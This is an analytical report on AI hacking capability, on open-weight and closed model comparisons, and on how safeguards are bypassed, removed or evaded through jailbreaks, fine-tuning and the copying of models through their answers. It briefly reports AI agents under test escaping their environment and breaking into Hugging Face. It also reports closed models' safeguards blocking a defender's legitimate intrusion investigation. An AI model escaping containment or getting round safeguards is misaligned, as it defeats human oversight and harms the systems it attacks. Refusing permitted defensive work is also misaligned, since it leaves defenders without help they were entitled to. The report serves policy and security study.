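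Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models used the same tools, without internet access, and had a budget of 200 million tokens per attempt. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it.

The first network, Doing Life, represents a small company that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the weaker ways of logging in are disabled. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no password and only a vulnerable website to attack, and the machines behind it run up-to-date software. Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had just solved, has no deliberate way in.

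| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, complete takeovers | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, average step reached (of 23) | 20 | 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced, complete takeovers | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 (best run reached step 21) |
| Zero Energy, complete takeovers | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These results do not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. With ten attempts each, a difference of 3 successes to 2 could easily be chance, and AISI accepts that it may have missed modest differences in either direction. Both models failed Zero Energy, so that test provides little evidence of how they compare. The finding that they are comparable is therefore based mostly on 20 attempts by each model at two versions of one network.

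Even so, this is a large change from July, when Kimi K3 completed the easier "Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro worked around the antivirus software, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify the model, because it refused none of the tasks.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful run cost about \$42 and notes that AISI gave no such figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost about the same, each takeover of Doing Life would cost around \$140 and each takeover of the advanced version around \$420, neither of which would stop a criminal group.

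Like "The Last Ones", the new networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Both versions of Doing Life contained a planted path to full control, and none of the networks included cloud services. AISI did not test exploit writing, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model could match Mythos 5 on these networks and still be well behind it on browser exploits.

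### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail in hacking mostly fall between four and seven months, but they measure different things. The table includes an estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag in months |
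|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks | About 4 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Length of tasks solved | 5.7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Index of benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long attacks | 4.5 to 4.9 |

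In July, open-weight models trailed by longer on long attacks than on narrow tasks, probably because a small weakness matters more over many steps. If a model completes each step 95% of the time, it has a 19% chance of completing 32 steps in a row. At 90% per step, the chance is 3%. Two models that score almost equally on single tasks can therefore differ widely in how often they complete an attack on a whole network. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that open-weight developers have since reduced this weakness.

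Token limits can also change how far open-weight models appear to trail. When AISI raised the limit on the narrow tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. But Lyptus Research found a large effect on GPT-5.3-Codex. The model could solve half of the tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours when it had 2 million tokens, and half of those that take 10.5 hours when it had 10 million.

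The firm estimates that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the gain from the larger budget matched about ten months of progress, more than any lag in the table. Nobody has shown that open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens. If they do, an attacker who uses many tokens could get more from an older open-weight model than a test with a strict token limit suggests.

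Evaluators also know the leading closed models better, since AISI has worked with several generations of Claude and GPT models. Attackers can work longer than AISI did on fitting a scaffold to one open-weight model, so the published lags probably overstate the gap a little.

The choice of dates can matter even more. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 23 October, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 12 days before its weights. On the closed side, Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which might have done as well on the new networks. Its lag could then start from either of two earlier dates:

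| Start of the count | To first release, 23 October | To public weights, 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 released, 9 June | 136 days | 148 days |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | 199 days | 211 days |
| Mythos Preview in use at Anthropic, 24 February | 241 days | 253 days |

The same open-weight model can be 4.5 or 8.3 months behind, depending on how the lag is measured. The last row measures how far Moonshot trailed Anthropic's laboratory, which most estimates omit because outsiders seldom know what developers have not released. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first unrestricted model to match Mythos Preview, Glasswing's first partners had 211 days before Kimi's weights became public, plus their few weeks of early testing. For exploit writing, GLM-5.3 may have cut that lead to 163 days or less.

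All these comparisons run the closed models with at least some safeguards switched off, so they measure capability rather than how much help an ordinary user could get. For an attacker who cannot get past classifiers like Fable 5's or obtain vetted access, GLM-5.3 may already be the better tool for writing exploits, even though it trails the closed models in these comparisons.

### A constant lag behind a moving frontier

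People may hear that the gap has held and conclude that the danger has too. But a constant lag means that open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones did a few months earlier. If the length of the tasks that closed models can solve doubles every *D* months, and open-weight models trail by *L* months, then at any moment

open-weight task length = closed task length × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

Lyptus Research put both *L* and *D* at 5.7 months, so open-weight models can handle tasks half as long as the best closed models can. Starting from hypothetical lengths of 8 and 4 hours, the two would develop like this:

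| Months from start | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 5.7 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 11.4 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |

Open-weight models trail closed ones by a constant lag, but the tasks that anyone can do with a downloaded model become four times as long in less than a year. The difference in task length, measured in hours, also keeps growing, which could make the closed models' lead look increasingly secure. Even defenders who keep a constant lead over attackers face stronger attacks over time, and unpatched software becomes easier to break into.

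In spring 2026, Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the capability trend. If open-weight developers had needed extra time to make up that lead, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived in March 2027 at the earliest, but they seem to have needed almost none. Even measured from Mythos Preview's announcement, the lag to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights was 6.9 months, within AISI's original estimate of 4 to 7 months.

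The next jump in capability came with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, one that can also take over Zero Energy would arrive between early January and early April 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

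## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: safeguards before an open-weight release

Before releasing an open-weight model, its developer can limit how much the model helps attackers hack by leaving hacking out of its training, training it to refuse, testing what a hostile user could turn it into, or letting defenders use it first. After the weights are public, the developer can protect only its own hosted service. In the second half of 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks, while another Chinese company, Moonshot, cut hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

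### GLM-5.2 and refusals

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, tested the model on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports these results and adds that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

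CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. The two results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks looked like ordinary technical work.

A security consultant told Axios for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that about a week after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. The consultant also said that many of the AI-written exploits and malware that researchers had found in real use weren't very good, because few criminals yet had the skill to use the models well.

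Stronger refusals would have deterred some casual users of GLM-5.2 but done little against anyone willing to modify the weights. A developer worried about serious attackers therefore has to consider limiting the model's hacking ability or delaying its release.

### How GLM-5.3 learned to write exploits

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had kept GLM-5.2's base model and changed only the later training, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated workspaces and earns rewards for success. Z.ai deliberately included tasks that rewarded finding security flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's ability to exploit flaws then grew more than Z.ai had intended. The company's own model page, *GLM-5.3*, calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Its test results show where most of the improvement came:

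| Z.ai's tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Progress towards full exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Exploits completed within six hours (ExploitGym, 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 |

"Emergent" is a fair description of the exploit writing, but Z.ai had trained for the discovery of flaws on purpose.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public for 59 days when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The table also implies that anyone with enough computing power and a similar training method could in principle have produced a comparable hacking model from those weights. Few attackers have those resources, but a government might. Tests of a model as released can therefore greatly understate what its weights make possible.

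### What the two-week delay achieved

Z.ai said it would use the two weeks before publication to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that selected security partners would test the model in controlled environments during that time. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Z.ai could enforce that restriction only on its own service, and it acknowledged that it would lose control of how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

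The partners were mostly Chinese. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The partners and Z.ai had found 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including flaws in Android, Windows and macOS. Axios describes more than 1,000 of these as critical and high severity, and ChinaTechNews as medium to high.

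Z.ai published these totals on the day it announced the delay, so they cover only work done before the extra two weeks. They show that some partners' lead time began before 14 August. None of these firms was a launch partner in Glasswing, so the arrangement may have given Chinese defenders a head start that Anthropic's programme had not.

For everyone else, two weeks was very short. Maintainers in Anthropic's programme took about that long, on average, to patch one serious flaw after receiving the report. A defender who first got GLM-5.3 on 14 August would also have needed time to find the flaw and get the patch installed.

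The delay also covered only the weights of the full model. Z.ai was already selling access to that model, with subscriptions from \$18 a month, and had published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. Z.ai could monitor its hosted service for misuse, but once it published Flash's weights, it could no longer monitor how people used whatever hacking ability the smaller model has.

The full weights were public by early September. The model page lists benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but no safety test results, findings from the partners or description of the strengthened safeguards. Soon after release, the page showed 410,074 downloads in a month. Automated systems can download the same model many times, so the number of users is certainly lower, but no recall could have reached them all. The page also linked to 37 compressed versions, which need less memory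 to run, and three versions that other people had trained further.

Outside tests suggest that any strengthening achieved little. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They had no comparable measurement from before the delay, so Z.ai may have made some progress. But Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, estimates that removing the safeguards altogether costs about \$1,200.

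Vonk also reports that in Anthropic's exploit tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. One researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models like this one, but Irregular, an outside testing firm, also recorded its best result yet for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

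### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce the ability itself. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training, so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. It also trained a version without the cuts and gave both versions its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin reports the scores:

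| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Comparing two versions of the same model is a good way to measure the effect of filtering, because filtering should be the main difference between them. Filtering lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. However, the unfiltered version had scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that can exploit four flaws out of five is still very useful to an attacker, who can usually try another flaw if one fails.

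Moonshot met its own standard. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's model on this test, and would have beaten it without the cuts. That limits what the release added for attackers if the test is a good guide to real attacks. There is some reason to doubt that it is, since Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but had not completed any exploits on ExploitBench. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the figures until Moonshot released the weights. AISI later tested the released model on simulated networks, where it performed about as well as Mythos 5 and refused nothing.

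### Why coding skill makes up for missing hacking lessons

Kimi K3.1 Pro solved well over twice as many of the exploit tasks as Kimi K3, even with the hacking material removed from its training. The gain must have come largely from the rest of the training. Moonshot says on its Kimi blog that it built the model on Kimi K3 and gave it much more practice across hundreds of kinds of work, including long programming tasks.

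Much of that practice carries over to hacking. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out why a program fails, write another program, run it and correct it when it doesn't work. It learns all of this from ordinary debugging. A model that debugs well enough may need only a description of the flaw and the chance to experiment. Developers can't remove debugging from the training without ruining the product. Moonshot's cuts did no obvious damage to Kimi K3.1 Pro's programming ability. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5.

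Moonshot also applied the filter late, because it started from Kimi K3 and could cut hacking material only from the added training, not from the text Kimi K3 had already learned from. A developer that filtered from the beginning might remove more, although general programming skill would still make it possible to recover hacking ability.

Anthropic's models provide similar evidence. The company avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and the model stayed weak at writing exploits. But Mythos Preview became exceptionally good at writing them without explicit hacking training. Leaving the training out may therefore delay the skill without preventing it, and the delay probably shrinks as models get better at programming.

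Further training could shorten it again. The 81% applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and someone with the weights can add the hacking practice that Moonshot left out. The model has nearly three trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), so training it further takes more hardware than most criminals could get, but a company or state that already trains models could do it.

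### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, after a delay for extra safety tests. OpenAI's paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company tried to find out what an attacker could do with the weights. The researchers played the attacker, in a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it web access and practice on tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained another on hacking puzzles in a programming environment.

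Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The method is a better basis for a release decision than a refusal test, because it measures the model after a simulated attacker has removed the safeguards and improved the skill. But if OpenAI's researchers had used a weaker training method than a later attacker, they would have underestimated the worst case. GLM-5.3 shows how much a whole company can improve a fixed base model through further training.

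gpt-oss's refusals did not last. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed since its release, and thousands of such versions of open-weight models overall. That doesn't refute OpenAI's study, which had assumed that attackers would get rid of the refusals. The decision rested on how weak the modified model was. The same test on a 2026 model might well give a different answer, since GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits before anyone modifies it.

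Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI was measuring against a baseline that kept changing. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek has the same problem. Each developer in turn can truthfully say that its model adds little to what attackers already have. If ten releases in a row each raised the best open-weight score by five points, none would look like a large step, but together they would take it from 33% to 83%. Still, one developer that holds back cannot stop this rise while its rivals keep publishing, and no single release can easily be blamed for the total.

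### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have looked for safeguards that remain in the weights even when someone tries to remove them. Some design models to resist harmful retraining, and others try to erase dangerous knowledge after training. Özcan and colleagues report that, according to critics, these methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against determined attempts to get around them. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on either approach and want developers to invest more in both.

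Filtering the training data looks more promising, since a model cannot simply switch back on knowledge it never acquired. AISI's early evidence was encouraging, but Moonshot's result suggests filtering works less well for exploit writing. It may work better in biology, where a model cannot run quick experiments to replace missing facts.

No method tried on a leading open-weight model in 2026 has been shown to keep hacking ability from a capable attacker. Moonshot's filter measurably reduced that ability, which Z.ai's safeguards do not appear to have done.

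Some companies add safeguards that run outside the model. Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, but an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately would leave it out. Closed models have serious weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI tested two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, and discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred. However, both companies can still fix the models that everyone uses.

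### The case for open release

An incident at Hugging Face, the company that hosts most published models, including GLM-5.3, supports the case for open weights. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to investigate using American frontier models, their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A defender in the middle of an intrusion cannot easily wait for an identity check, and even Anthropic's newer programme allows two days for its fastest decisions.

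Private hosting also lets a company examine its own unpatched flaws in confidence and protects it from losing the model overnight, as Fable 5's customers did in June. But the company has to handle access controls, logging and monitoring itself, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. Open weights also let independent researchers test and modify a model in ways a hosted service doesn't allow.

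The predicted wave of attacks had also not appeared by early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that he thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is only weak evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because a month is short for planning, carrying out and investigating an attack, and running a private copy leaves no provider's records that could link an attack to the model.

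Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a defence built to stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. He says hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who run its systems and can change them the same day. A hospital or water utility usually depends on suppliers to fix its equipment, and may have to wait until it can safely take a machine out of service. An open-weight model can help the supplier find a flaw sooner, but does little for a hospital that hasn't installed last month's fixes. Holding back the weights for longer would give the hospital time to install those fixes. It would also leave a company in Hugging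 Face's position dependent on closed models, and on their developers' permission, the next time someone breaks into its systems.

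## Distillation and weight theft: copying a closed model without permission

According to Anthropic and the US government, Z.ai and Moonshot trained their models partly on answers from American models. Safeguards that detect dangerous requests do little to prevent such copying, because the copier can learn a lot from the answers to harmless requests. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids those safeguards altogether, because they can run the model without the developer's service.

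### How a developer copies a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves the answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, unauthorised copying of another company's model on an industrial scale.

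The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student and grade its attempts. Copiers particularly want the reasoning the teacher produces before answering, because a student usually learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attacks in February 2026. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

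Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Accounts, September report |
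|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | n/a | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Z.ai | n/a | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one campaign |
| Xiaomi | n/a | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |
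| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | n/a | No figure |
| SenseTime | n/a | No figure | n/a | No figure |

Anthropic had already written to two US senators about Alibaba in June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one covered by the September count, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

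DeepSeek's figure grew about 80-fold between the two reports, but better detection may explain some of that growth. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a company learned. For example, Z.ai used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers apparently did not know, and some of the requests DeepSeek forwarded contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

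### How Anthropic traced them

A single distillation request usually looks ordinary, since any business might ask Claude to act as a data analyst and explain its reasoning. The pattern became visible when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt.

Counting requests per account would have missed some of this activity. Moonshot's relayed requests came to fewer than six per account per day, less than many individual customers send. By contrast, Alibaba's campaign at its peak sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 850 per account.

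Anthropic linked accounts through their internet addresses, shared payment methods and the technical data attached to requests. Other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of the links. The data led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

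This is good evidence about who sent the requests, but outsiders cannot inspect it. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, treats the counts as allegations by the providers and notes that not all of a proxy service's customers are training models. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has long argued for limiting China's access to advanced chips, a policy that these findings support.

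The US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report, and the sixth is StepFun. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They did not show how much of their evidence came from American developers, which makes their agreement with Anthropic count for less.

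### What the accused say

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a common, neutral technique and said American companies had distilled Chinese models too. The ministry defended the practice more than it denied the campaigns. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

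Some AI experts also reject the word "theft", arguing that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copiers still broke the developers' terms of use, and Anthropic says the proxy services paid for accounts with stolen credit cards.

### The suspicions about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on Fable 5's answers.

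*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. Xian wrote that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, so the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Xian's count leaves out the three days in June when Fable 5 was on sale before its suspension. A company could also add copied answers late in training, after most of the work on a model is finished. Still, about 18 days is a short time to collect the answers, train on them and test the result.

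In September the three agencies repeated the accusation, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own report from the same month. Anthropic found that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models. It also reported only one distillation case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai. The agencies may have had other evidence. There is strong public evidence that Moonshot copied Claude, but only weak evidence that Fable 5 contributed much to Kimi K3.

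Graphistry, a company that makes software for security investigations, first suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about this. The agencies later wrote that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026, and Anthropic recorded a ten-day campaign against Opus 4.8 in June. Z.ai therefore appears to have copied both models Graphistry named.

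The dates do not establish whether GLM-5.2 itself benefited from copying. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for 54 days when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, long enough for Z.ai to have used it. But Anthropic gave no exact dates for the June campaign, and anything Z.ai collected after the 16th could only have helped a later model. Similar test scores cannot settle the question either, because benchmarks do not separate a company's own progress from what it copied, as SCSP points out.

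### Why some skills copy better than others

Copiers mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, step-by-step reasoning and using software tools. Ordinary answers in these areas contain much of what is needed to train a student model, and there is no reason for a safeguard to block them. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation produced large gains in these skills with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

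Exploit writing is harder to copy from a well-guarded model. Fable 5's classifiers flagged almost every attempt on ExploitBench, so a copier who collected its answers would get few complete exploits. The scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit this explanation. It scored 158 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, close to Fable 5's 163, but completed no exploits on ExploitBench. Leading US models completed many when tested with their safeguards off, and The Decoder points out that a copier could hardly have reached those abilities through the public service. But Moonshot may have done little training on exploits, which would produce the same scores without any copying.

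Distillation also works poorly for long tasks. Records of successful work contain few of the mistakes a student model will make, so training on them gives it little chance to learn how to recover. Developers usually deal with this by letting the student practise through trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power.

Blocking a model's answers about hacking may not keep hacking ability out of a distilled copy for long. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The company published no figures, but the finding fits Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was good at exploiting flaws despite Moonshot's cuts to its training.

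According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and tried to collect Fable 5's solutions. Fable 5's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai's staff switched to the leading model of another American company, which Anthropic did not name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

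If this account is right, Fable 5's classifiers worked as Anthropic intended, and Z.ai still released a model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. As long as several companies sell models of similar ability, anyone trying to copy one can choose the model with the weakest protection. The account also suggests that Z.ai's description of GLM-5.3's hacking ability as "emergent" is incomplete.

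### What the countermeasures achieved

Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them together. It runs classifiers that look for signs of distillation, and it can require account holders to prove their identity. With Fable 5.1, it blocked a common way to access the model's full reasoning.

Bans have interrupted campaigns without ending them. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a separate reselling platform that served biology researchers, but the operator returned within days.

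Similarly, a filter that stops 99% of techniques may achieve little if the copier can find the other 1% and reuse them. One company tried more than 12,000 different requests to get at Claude's reasoning. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few that worked to launch a larger campaign.

Account checks also miss a company that never opens an account. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that recorded their users' exchanges with Claude. MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic sees as a sign that it was set up to collect training data.

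Z.ai's retreat from Fable 5 is the clearest success. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Restricting access seems to prevent copying better than screening does, though it also excludes defenders who do not qualify for access.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that the data are less useful to them. An honest customer whom a developer suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing it. This could harm someone checking software for flaws more than a refusal would, because they might trust a review that had missed a flaw.

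Copying also requires chips, both to process the answers and to train the student model. Anthropic argues that export controls therefore limit distillation as well as independent training. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad, which would make the controls less effective.

### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published a study in 2024 on how developers could protect their model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the study, which the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote. The researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights, including using stolen passwords, compromising suppliers, breaking into buildings and bribing employees. They estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, and defined a security level to match each class.

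In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same scheme to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper, and found 44 ways this knowledge could get out.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What protecting insights involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Security fundamentals |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Industry best practice |
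| 3 | Organised crime groups and insiders | Formal classification of data, programmes against insider threats, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Routine operations by the states most capable at hacking | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by those states | Stricter versions of the level 4 measures |

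A developer can keep a model's weights on a few well-guarded machines, and the size of the weights makes them slow to copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If the developer of a closed model that size limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding its weights to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 32 days to copy them.

An insight may fit into a few sentences. It exists in code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and employees may give it away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Experts consulted for the study thought even amateurs could easily exploit people and sloppy procedures.

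The main way to protect a developer's insights is to give each person and system only part of them. This slows research, so a developer might reasonably aim for security level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. Anyone who steals the weights may still learn some of the methods behind them.

### How well developers guard their weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have the measures for the lower security levels. They think a company could reach level 3 and still operate much as it does now, but that levels 4 and 5 would change how it works and might require government help.

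When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the measures were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. On RAND's scale, that level of protection is below level 4 and, for some insiders, below level 3.

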